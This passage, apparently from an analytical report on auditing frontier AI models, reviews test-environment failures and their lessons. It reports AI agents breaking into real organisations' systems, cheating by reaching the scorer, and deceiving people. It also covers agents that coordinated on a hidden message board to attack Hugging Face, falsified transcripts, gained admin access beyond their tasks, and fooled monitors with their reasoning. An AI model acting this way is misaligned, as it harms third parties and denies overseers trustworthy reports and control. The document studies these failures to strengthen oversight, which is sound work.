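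Each of those reports could be accurate, and readers still couldn't detect the distortion by studying them, because it comes from the missing reports. Nobody has shown that any company left METR's pilot, and four participants are far too few for a calculation like this. But the same clause in a regular industry-wide exercise would gradually make its results less informative.

Letting companies withdraw silently can be justified in a first attempt. They were handing over sensitive material under an untested process, and some might have refused if withdrawing had meant a damaging headline. If METR had announced every departure, a company with something to hide could have declined to start, which would have produced the same bias at an earlier stage. An auditor can reduce both problems by publishing the names of the companies it invited and those that finished. If companies won't agree to be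 named, the auditor could publish only the counts, such as six invited, five started and four finished, so that readers could see how much might be missing.

An auditor that withdraws can also say so publicly. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has assessed, and the February 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Such an entry prevents readers from mistaking the missing assessment for a pass and lets journalists and customers ask both sides what happened. It is not evidence that the model was unsafe.

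### What a report should state about its own access

In its pilot report, METR said that companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. METR also acknowledged that companies had cut some interesting details supporting its key claims, which it did not note because it did not consider the loss important enough. Omitting such notes is a reasonable way to keep a report readable, but it leaves the auditor to judge how much its own conclusions suffered. A count of the redactions, with the section and general subject of each, would let readers form their own view without revealing any secret.

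A list of what the auditor received is also hard to interpret without a list of what it asked for. "We interviewed seven employees" might describe an auditor who wanted seven or one who wanted 30. For an imaginary audit, a good access statement might look like this:

From 3 to 28 March, the auditors remotely tested two versions of the model, one with safeguards off. They did not test the version released in April. They asked for all the training tasks and received a fifth of them, which the company selected. They asked to interview 12 employees and met seven, each with a company lawyer present. The company read this report before publication and could not block it, but removed four passages. Two of these support the finding on monitoring, and readers cannot check that finding without them. The company could have ended the audit at any time, but the auditors would have announced it. They received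 no fee, and the company gave them free use of its models.

This short statement changes how readers would weigh the report's findings. They would give little weight to a finding of no problems in training, because the company chose which fifth of the tasks the auditors saw. They would also wonder what the other five employees might have said. But a finding that the model has a dangerous ability would be as strong as before, because one success is enough to prove it.

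## Running tests in shared environments

Auditors rarely have a test environment entirely to themselves. An auditor inside a company works on the company's computers and depends on its logs. Test runs may share a network, a scoring program or an internet connection. Auditors who have never met may use the same tasks, software and AI models for grading answers. Sharing saves time and money, but it can also produce wrong results that nobody notices. This happened in 2026 to Anthropic and Britain's AISI, two of the most experienced testers in the field.

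### Working from the developer's logs

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

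This looks like an honest mistake. But even an auditor who had carefully gone through all 141,006 runs in July would have confirmed the wrong number. To catch such a gap, the auditor needs a count of the runs from a source other than the log search, such as records of computing use or the test vendor's bills. If the vendor billed for 150,000 runs and the developer hands over 141,006 transcripts, nearly 9,000 runs are unaccounted for.

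The auditor can also plant fake incidents in the logs to see whether the search finds them. If the search finds all 20 fakes, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is still 14%, and that bound applies to real incidents only if the fakes resemble them. Planting fakes doesn't help with a folder that nobody searches, which was Anthropic's problem, so the auditor also needs the count.

Working on the developer's systems also exposes the auditor's private tasks. To check whether they have leaked into training, an auditor can hold back a fifth of them until the last day and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much worse on the held-back tasks may have been trained on the others. The auditor can also run a few of the same tasks through the public product to check whether the developer provided a different version for testing.

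### The wrongly connected Anthropic tests

Anthropic and the security firm Irregular shared responsibility for the tests in which Claude broke into real systems. Irregular built the environment, and a misconfiguration left machines in it connected to the internet. The evaluations and the prompt telling Claude it had no internet access were Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection. Either company could have found it by testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the runs or reading more of the transcripts afterwards.

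The tests were meant to measure whether Claude could find a hidden piece of data in an invented company's network. In the affected runs it attacked something else, so those runs are poor evidence about that ability. Only seven runs across the four incidents involved a break-in, too few to change an average much. But Claude could have used an open connection to look up help in other runs too, so an auditor would need to recheck all the scores from that environment.

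The error also made it harder to judge Claude's intentions. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had received a false instruction and said they believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

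Anthropic then built a simulated version of the faulty test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But a model that thinks its targets are simulated is correct in this version, so a safe replica cannot provide the same evidence as the original error. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

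*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular's wrongly connected networks also held models being tested for OpenAI and Meta. In a statement quoted by Paubox, an email security company, OpenAI mentions related incidents at other labs that used the same Irregular environment. So three developers that appeared to be running separate tests depended on one vendor's network settings.

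### AISI's incident in July

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from AISI's. Irregular's environment was online by mistake, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so it could measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself.

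In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Failure in those runs is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the task with a correct prompt. The fault may also have increased misconduct, since AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking. But the fault can't explain all the misconduct, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

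The runs also affected one another. One agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so they are much weaker evidence about how often agents misbehave than 19 unrelated cases would be. Comparing the two simulated networks would raise a similar problem, because an agent that used an earlier agent's work did not face the same task.

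None of this casts doubt on the most important finding, that a model will sometimes deceive real people to complete a task when nobody has told it to. One well-documented case is enough to show that.

An auditor can count a later agent as a separate trial only if they know it started from the same state as the others. They can check this by leaving a harmless marker wherever the model can write in the first run, then looking for it from the second. The auditor can't wipe everything on the open internet between runs, which is a good reason to limit access to a short list of sites. AISI is now building such controls into its simulated networks.

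### The head start in Zero Energy

By December, AISI was running its hardest cyber test without internet access. This time, the setup error was inside the simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs and a twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem.

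The models were supposed to start outside the network and work their way in, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). They still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", security testers' term for exercises in which the attacker already has a foothold.

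The result therefore shows that the models can take over this network once they have a foothold, but not that they can get the foothold, which AISI had also set out to test. The median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra also excludes the cost of getting the foothold. The comparison between the two Astra models still holds, since both had the same advantage. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol had it too, its failures are slightly stronger evidence of its limits than they would have been without the error.

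AISI discloses other differences from a real company. No human defenders were watching, the network was small, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well with the software that simulated the machines. This last difference is easy to overlook because AISI weakened the target for technical reasons unrelated to the question being tested. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and will test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

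### When the model can reach the scorer

Many tests of AI agents give a point for a right answer, whether or not the agent did the work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute looked for forbidden shortcuts in its cyber tests, including attempts to get the answer out of the testing software. All five models tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

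If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had worked, and it would otherwise have failed those runs, they would have added 14 percentage points to its score. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in their figures. AISI says that cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

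An auditor can't establish whether a model cheated just by asking it. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them and called them wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. An auditor has to look at what the model did, and can also include a few tasks that have no legitimate solution. If a model scores on one of those, either the scoring is broken or the model accessed something it shouldn't have.

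AISI once gave a model an impossible task by accident. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Anyone who includes impossible tasks deliberately should therefore first make sure the environment is sealed.

### Why a second auditor may add little

Hiring a second auditor may protect against these errors, but it helps less if both auditors tend to miss the same things.

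Suppose each of them misses a flaw with probability p. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their errors have a correlation r, the probability that both miss it is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

A miss either happens or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p). The added term is the covariance, which is r times that variance. With p = 0.3, both auditors miss the flaw 9% of the time when r = 0 and 19.5% of the time when r = 0.5. When r = 1, both miss it 30% of the time, the same rate as one auditor working alone.

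The second auditor would catch 70% of the flaws that the first missed if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 it catches only 35%.

In the earlier example, one pass lowered the chance of a dangerous capability from 20% to 7%. A second pass from a test of the same quality would lower it to 2.2% if the tests were independent, but only to 4.6% if r = 0.5.

Correlation can also produce false alarms that seem well supported. If two auditors use the same broken scorer, both may report an ability that the model doesn't have.

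Having independent errors is different from being financially independent. Two auditors with no financial tie to the developer or to each other may still make the same mistake because both stopped every run at a million tokens, while two teams on the same payroll might have nearly unrelated errors if they use different methods.

Shared materials are common in AI testing. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of ready-made tests. The Decoder reports that AISI built the advanced tasks in its 95-task cyber suite with two security firms, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. A developer who cites both Irregular and AISI therefore has less independent evidence than if the two had worked separately, though their collaboration isn't evidence that those tasks shared the fault in Anthropic's tests.

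Public tasks also become less informative over time. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model by the consultancy noze, notes that the model scored 100% on the public cyber benchmark ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the gap may be because the new tasks are harder, and some because the old ones were in the model's training data. Either way, ten auditors who all ran the old version would have agreed on 100% and missed the gap.

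### Experiments with language models

Auditors increasingly use language models to grade answers and search transcripts, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

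Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers know of no public connection between the two. An auditor who picks the best model from each of two companies may get less variety than expected.

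*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The researchers also gave the 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers matched the judge's.

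Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine judges. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the two in the wrong order.

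Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model as a judge, grading other models against its own answers. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. The second error matters a lot in tests for dangerous abilities, where a new model may be better than any available judge. A judge without an answer key would then make the model look less capable than it is.

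Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of the confusions in those unanimous errors, judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

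Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which still makes the ten worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including ones from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis had ignored the judges' shared errors.

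As the panel grows, its value approaches that of 1/r independent judges, where r is the correlation between the panel's judges. At a correlation of 0.21, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

The formula also applies to test runs that affect each other. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's July exercise. If those runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 36%. If the outcomes had a correlation of just 0.1, the 43 runs would provide about as much information as eight independent runs, and the range would widen to roughly 5% to 55%. AISI has not published a correlation, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

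All four studies used questions with known answers, which most of an auditor's questions lack, so their results don't establish r for two teams assessing whether a model is deceptive. But one of Anthropic's checks suggests that the problem carries over. The company tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the main cases in the four incidents. It reports that the monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5 because they accepted its argument that the environment was simulated, which was the same error the model had made.

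### What to share and what to keep separate

Auditors have good reasons to share test environments. If every auditor used different tasks, nobody could tell whether a new model scored higher than the last one because it was more dangerous or because its test was easier. A second team can rerun a test only if the first team hands over the tasks and the software. Users also have more chances to find bugs in a popular tool like Inspect than in a program that one auditor wrote last month. Realistic environments are also expensive. Even AISI had help with Zero Energy from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and few private auditors could arrange such help for each audit.

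The developer's own systems may be the most realistic test environment. For example, an auditor checking the claim that Anthropic's monitors would catch an agent misbehaving inside the company learns more by testing the real monitors than by building an imitation.

But a weak separate test can be more useful than a strong shared one. Suppose the first auditor misses a flaw 30% of the time. If a second test also misses it 30% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first auditor's, there is a 19.5% chance that both miss it. If the second test instead misses the flaw half the time, but its errors are unrelated to the first auditor's, the chance falls to 15%. In this example, any unrelated test that catches more than 35% of flaws is better than the correlated one.

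Separate environments can also reveal disagreements worth investigating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's later tests, the same model succeeded in all 11 attempts to take over a network that the institute describes as hardened. This disagreement would not have come to light if AISI had reused Irregular's targets. It may be due to the head start in Zero Energy, the disabled Windows feature, or a difference in what the two organisations mean by "hardened". A company deciding how much to spend on its defences would want to know which.

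The sensible compromise is probably for auditors to share software and a common set of tasks, so that their results can be compared, while each keeps some tasks, an environment and a scoring method of its own. When an auditor's results from the shared tests differ from those from its own, it should publish both.

### A practical minimum

Four checks would have caught or limited most of the failures above, and a small auditor can afford all of them.

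| Check | What the auditor does | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation test | Before the model starts, tries to reach the internet, other runs, the scorer and every off-limits machine from each machine the model can use; repeats this after any change | Irregular's open connection; the router in Zero Energy |
| Known-answer tasks | Has an expert solve each task by the intended route, using the exact prompt the model will get; adds some very easy tasks and some impossible ones | AISI's faulty prompts |
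| Independently held logs | Copies transcripts and network traffic, as they arise, to storage that the developer, the vendor and the model cannot alter; checks the number of runs against computing records | The transcripts missing from Anthropic's first search |
| Second scorer | Has a person, or a model from a different family, rescore a sample without seeing the first scores | Cheating that looks like success; judges that favour similar models |

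Isolation tests find accidental misconfigurations but don't reassess risks that were accepted deliberately. In early July, UK AISI described a two-week search for misconfigurations in a copy of its own research platform. Its staff used AI models in the search and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The July incident began less than three weeks later, and such a search would not have prevented it, because the open internet connection was deliberate. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. So an auditor should also list the permissions it has granted on purpose and reconsider them for each new model.

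The logs are more useful if somebody watches them during the test. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents had different causes but all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. For a long run, the auditor needs someone on call with the authority to shut down at least the auditor's own test.

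The second scorer is the easiest check to do badly, because a second model may catch almost nothing that the first one missed. An auditor can measure this with a small set of trusted examples, which Hossain and colleagues recommend using to find the errors that judges share. Suppose the auditor gives two scorers 100 transcripts that people have confirmed contain misbehaviour. Each scorer misses 30, and 20 of those are the same transcripts, so the second scorer catches only 10 of the 30 that the first one misses. The formula gives r = (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.52. The auditor would do better to replace the second scorer with a person, or with a program that checks only the model's actions, and measure again.

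If a check fails after the tests have finished, the auditor can rerun the affected tests or narrow the claim. AISI narrowed its claim about Zero Energy and stated the error in the same report as the result. An auditor working to a developer's release date will often have time only to narrow the claim, and should then make sure the narrower claim is the one in the summary.

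## A worked case: the outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had a much larger test failure. From 7 July, it ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a shared software repository as a message board. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why.

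The outside investigators' 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators described their methods and mistakes in unusual detail, so readers can follow how the evidence grew and judge how far to trust each finding.

### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work that evening. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They were unpaid but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

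OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the repository on the first date, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the last. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

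The investigators could judge only the agents' conduct. All other questions were out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the break-in went, how well the company had investigated it and whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a broad description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented on drafts. They state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

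It is hard to tell how common the behavior was without knowing exactly how many agents OpenAI launched. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that she could not reveal the number. The share of agents that found and used the message board would be about 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.3% if there were 90,000.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the reassembled set came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

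OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to study a break-in, but it leaves out agents that were doing other things and so makes the break-in look like the main activity. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant, and offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data.

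After a second visit on 5 and 6 August, the investigators had an estimate of the size of the gap. They had drawn 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The final estimate, which allowed for agents the search had missed, was that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

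Fifteen messages is a very small sample, but it was enough to detect a gap this large. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the activity, the chance of tracing six or fewer of the 15 would have been about three in a million.

OpenAI then invited the investigators for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This time it included every ExploitGym run by the two main models in the relevant week whose transcript mentioned the message board's address. Some of these were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

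Before they had the new transcripts, Cotra said, the investigators had not known whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was real coordination or a kind of play-acting. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that built on it. They learned that the attack had grown out of a much larger effort to cheat on the benchmark. Almost all the analysis in the published report comes from those last two days on site.

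### What the coverage check supports

The investigators repeated their check on the larger set. They traced 93 of 100 new, randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them. They matched six more to an agent but could not find the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased part of it. They could not find the author of the last one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Their sample had one miss in 100, which gives a best estimate of 99%, but the true share could be as low as about 95%. They estimate that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity, though the sample alone is consistent with anything from 86% to 97%.

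This is strong evidence that no large group of agents was posting on the board without the investigators' knowledge, but weaker evidence about agents that only read messages. The agents also communicated in other places, including outside services, though the investigators' scans suggested that these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. Messages that agents had deleted could not have appeared in the sample. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but they could not rule it out.

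An AI model also ran the search for this check. In the second-visit check, the search missed half of the authors that OpenAI later found in the same transcripts. Such misses make coverage look worse than it is, but false matches would make it look better, so an auditor who copies the method should have a person confirm a few of the matches.

### Altered records and an AI analyst

The agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. This matters less for findings that other records support. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts also show them losing access that day.

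A more widespread problem was that the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read all 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol instances searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, picked out the most interesting passages and wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from some of these searches, including the one for agents working in teams.

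Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators gave several examples of its mistakes as an analyst:

- While preparing an early figure, it left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- It reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behavior was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

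The last example is the most troubling. A second look can catch an ordinary error such as lost data, but here it repeated the bias of the first. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that this made them too charitable about the agents' deceptive behavior, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

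They had no evidence that Sol lied to them, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had. Cotra said their method was "completely not robust" to a model hiding the most worrying material.

The investigators may not have had a better option. Without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Commenters on the website LessWrong asked whether they could have used another company's model, which the report does not address. OpenAI might have refused to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor's servers, but it could have run an openly available model on its own. That would have avoided relying on a model involved in the incident, though models from different companies can miss the same things. People could also have read a few dozen randomly chosen stretches of transcript in full to measure how much Sol missed.

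### How firm each finding is

These problems do not affect all the findings equally.

| Finding | How firm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board | Well supported | The messages survive, and the investigators matched nearly all of their sample to an agent |
| Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway | Well supported | Their written reasoning shows it, and a few clear cases are enough |
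| Two models did almost all of it, with an unreleased research model responsible for about 95% | Well supported | Nearly all of the sampled messages came from their transcripts |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Provisional | An AI classifier made the count, which includes preparatory steps such as looking for leaked credentials |
| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Provisional | AI analysts selected and summarized much of the reasoning behind this |
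| No agent alerted a person | Provisional | One missed case would make it false |
| Impossible tasks drove agents to cheat | Provisional | It fits the transcripts, but nobody could rerun the test without such tasks |
| How training produced the behavior | Beyond reach | Out of scope, and the investigators had no training data |
| Whether the agents would have done worse things | Beyond reach | Out of scope, and the investigators could not run the main model |
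| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate | Beyond reach | Out of scope |

The investigators corrected OpenAI's public account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. The investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They kept going because they thought a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the agents could have passed days earlier. This explanation of what most agents wanted is provisional, but the investigators quote enough of the agents' reasoning to show that OpenAI's account was at least incomplete.

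A search that may miss cases can still support a claim that something was rare. Sol searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct. It found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents told anyone. Even if Sol missed nine cases in ten, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered telling a human. The claim that no agent told anyone is much easier to overturn, because a single missed case would disprove it.

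The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Cotra thinks this mattered more than the fact that the tasks involved hacking. She pointed to OpenAI's account of an agent that broke out of its environment during an impossible biology task. That case supports her explanation, but she acknowledged that someone would have to rerun the test with different impossible tasks to know whether it is right.

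The investigators were also not allowed to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, although several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Nine days after the report came out, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had used a German website for programmers in the same way. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after the Reuters story. According to The Next Web, two outsiders, including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, had discovered more than 15,000 edits by searching the open web, with no access to OpenAI's systems. They had no agreement limiting their questions, and they found evidence on a question that was outside the investigators' scope.

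The more alarming activity came in the six days after 13 July, when the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Cotra said everything she knew about this came from OpenAI's report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, and that the work by METR and Redwood informed OpenAI's own analysis. Because the investigators worked from OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on their results, a reader should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

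### Was it independent?

In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it, end the arrangement, or decline to invite the same people next time. This commenter praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted outsiders to have the access that American accident investigators get, by law if necessary.

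A third critic thought METR should have withdrawn. The investigators' main evidence begins after agents had learned to coordinate through the repository, and the critic saw little point in studying the agents' behavior without records of how the coordination started. The investigation's 18-day scope included that earlier activity, but the investigators saw only one transcript from the first 11 days. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days after that transcript. Another commenter said METR had some leverage because OpenAI had already announced METR's participation.

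In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf rejects trade secrets, particularly about the research model, as a possible reason for OpenAI to limit outsiders' access. Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at a policy nonprofit. She points out that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to those systems.

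The investigators' own view is much more favorable. They thought it was very valuable that OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way. They found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, and noted that the company had shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had identified. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, called OpenAI's sharing of data and staff time an excellent precedent.

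The investigators wanted good relations with developers because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their judgment calls, as similar concerns did in METR's Frontier Risk Report, and is a reason to read their praise for OpenAI more skeptically than their findings about the agents.

The critics are right that OpenAI controlled too much for the report to be an independent verdict on the company. It would probably count as moderately independent on Bogen's scale. But the critics underrate what the outsiders achieved. Without the outsiders' check on coverage, OpenAI might never have assembled the larger set of transcripts, and the public might still think the agents were only trying to get the answers. If METR had withdrawn in early August, OpenAI's account would have been the only detailed one from anyone with access to the transcripts.

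Still, the investigators got that larger set because OpenAI changed its mind. On 3 August it had chosen to go ahead without the fuller data, and the terms did not oblige it to reconsider. A better agreement would have specified a minimum coverage, such as 90% of sampled messages, and required OpenAI to keep supplying transcripts until the set reached that minimum.

### What a full investigation would need

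On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers. METR had already collected 44 such cases from four companies. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the most serious incidents. Investigators would try to establish what motives drove the behavior, how those motives arose in training, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

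| What METR proposed | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, plus time for writing elsewhere |
| The ability to run every model in the incident and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, and one from before it |
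| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | None |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
| A judgment on whether the fixes would work | Out of scope |

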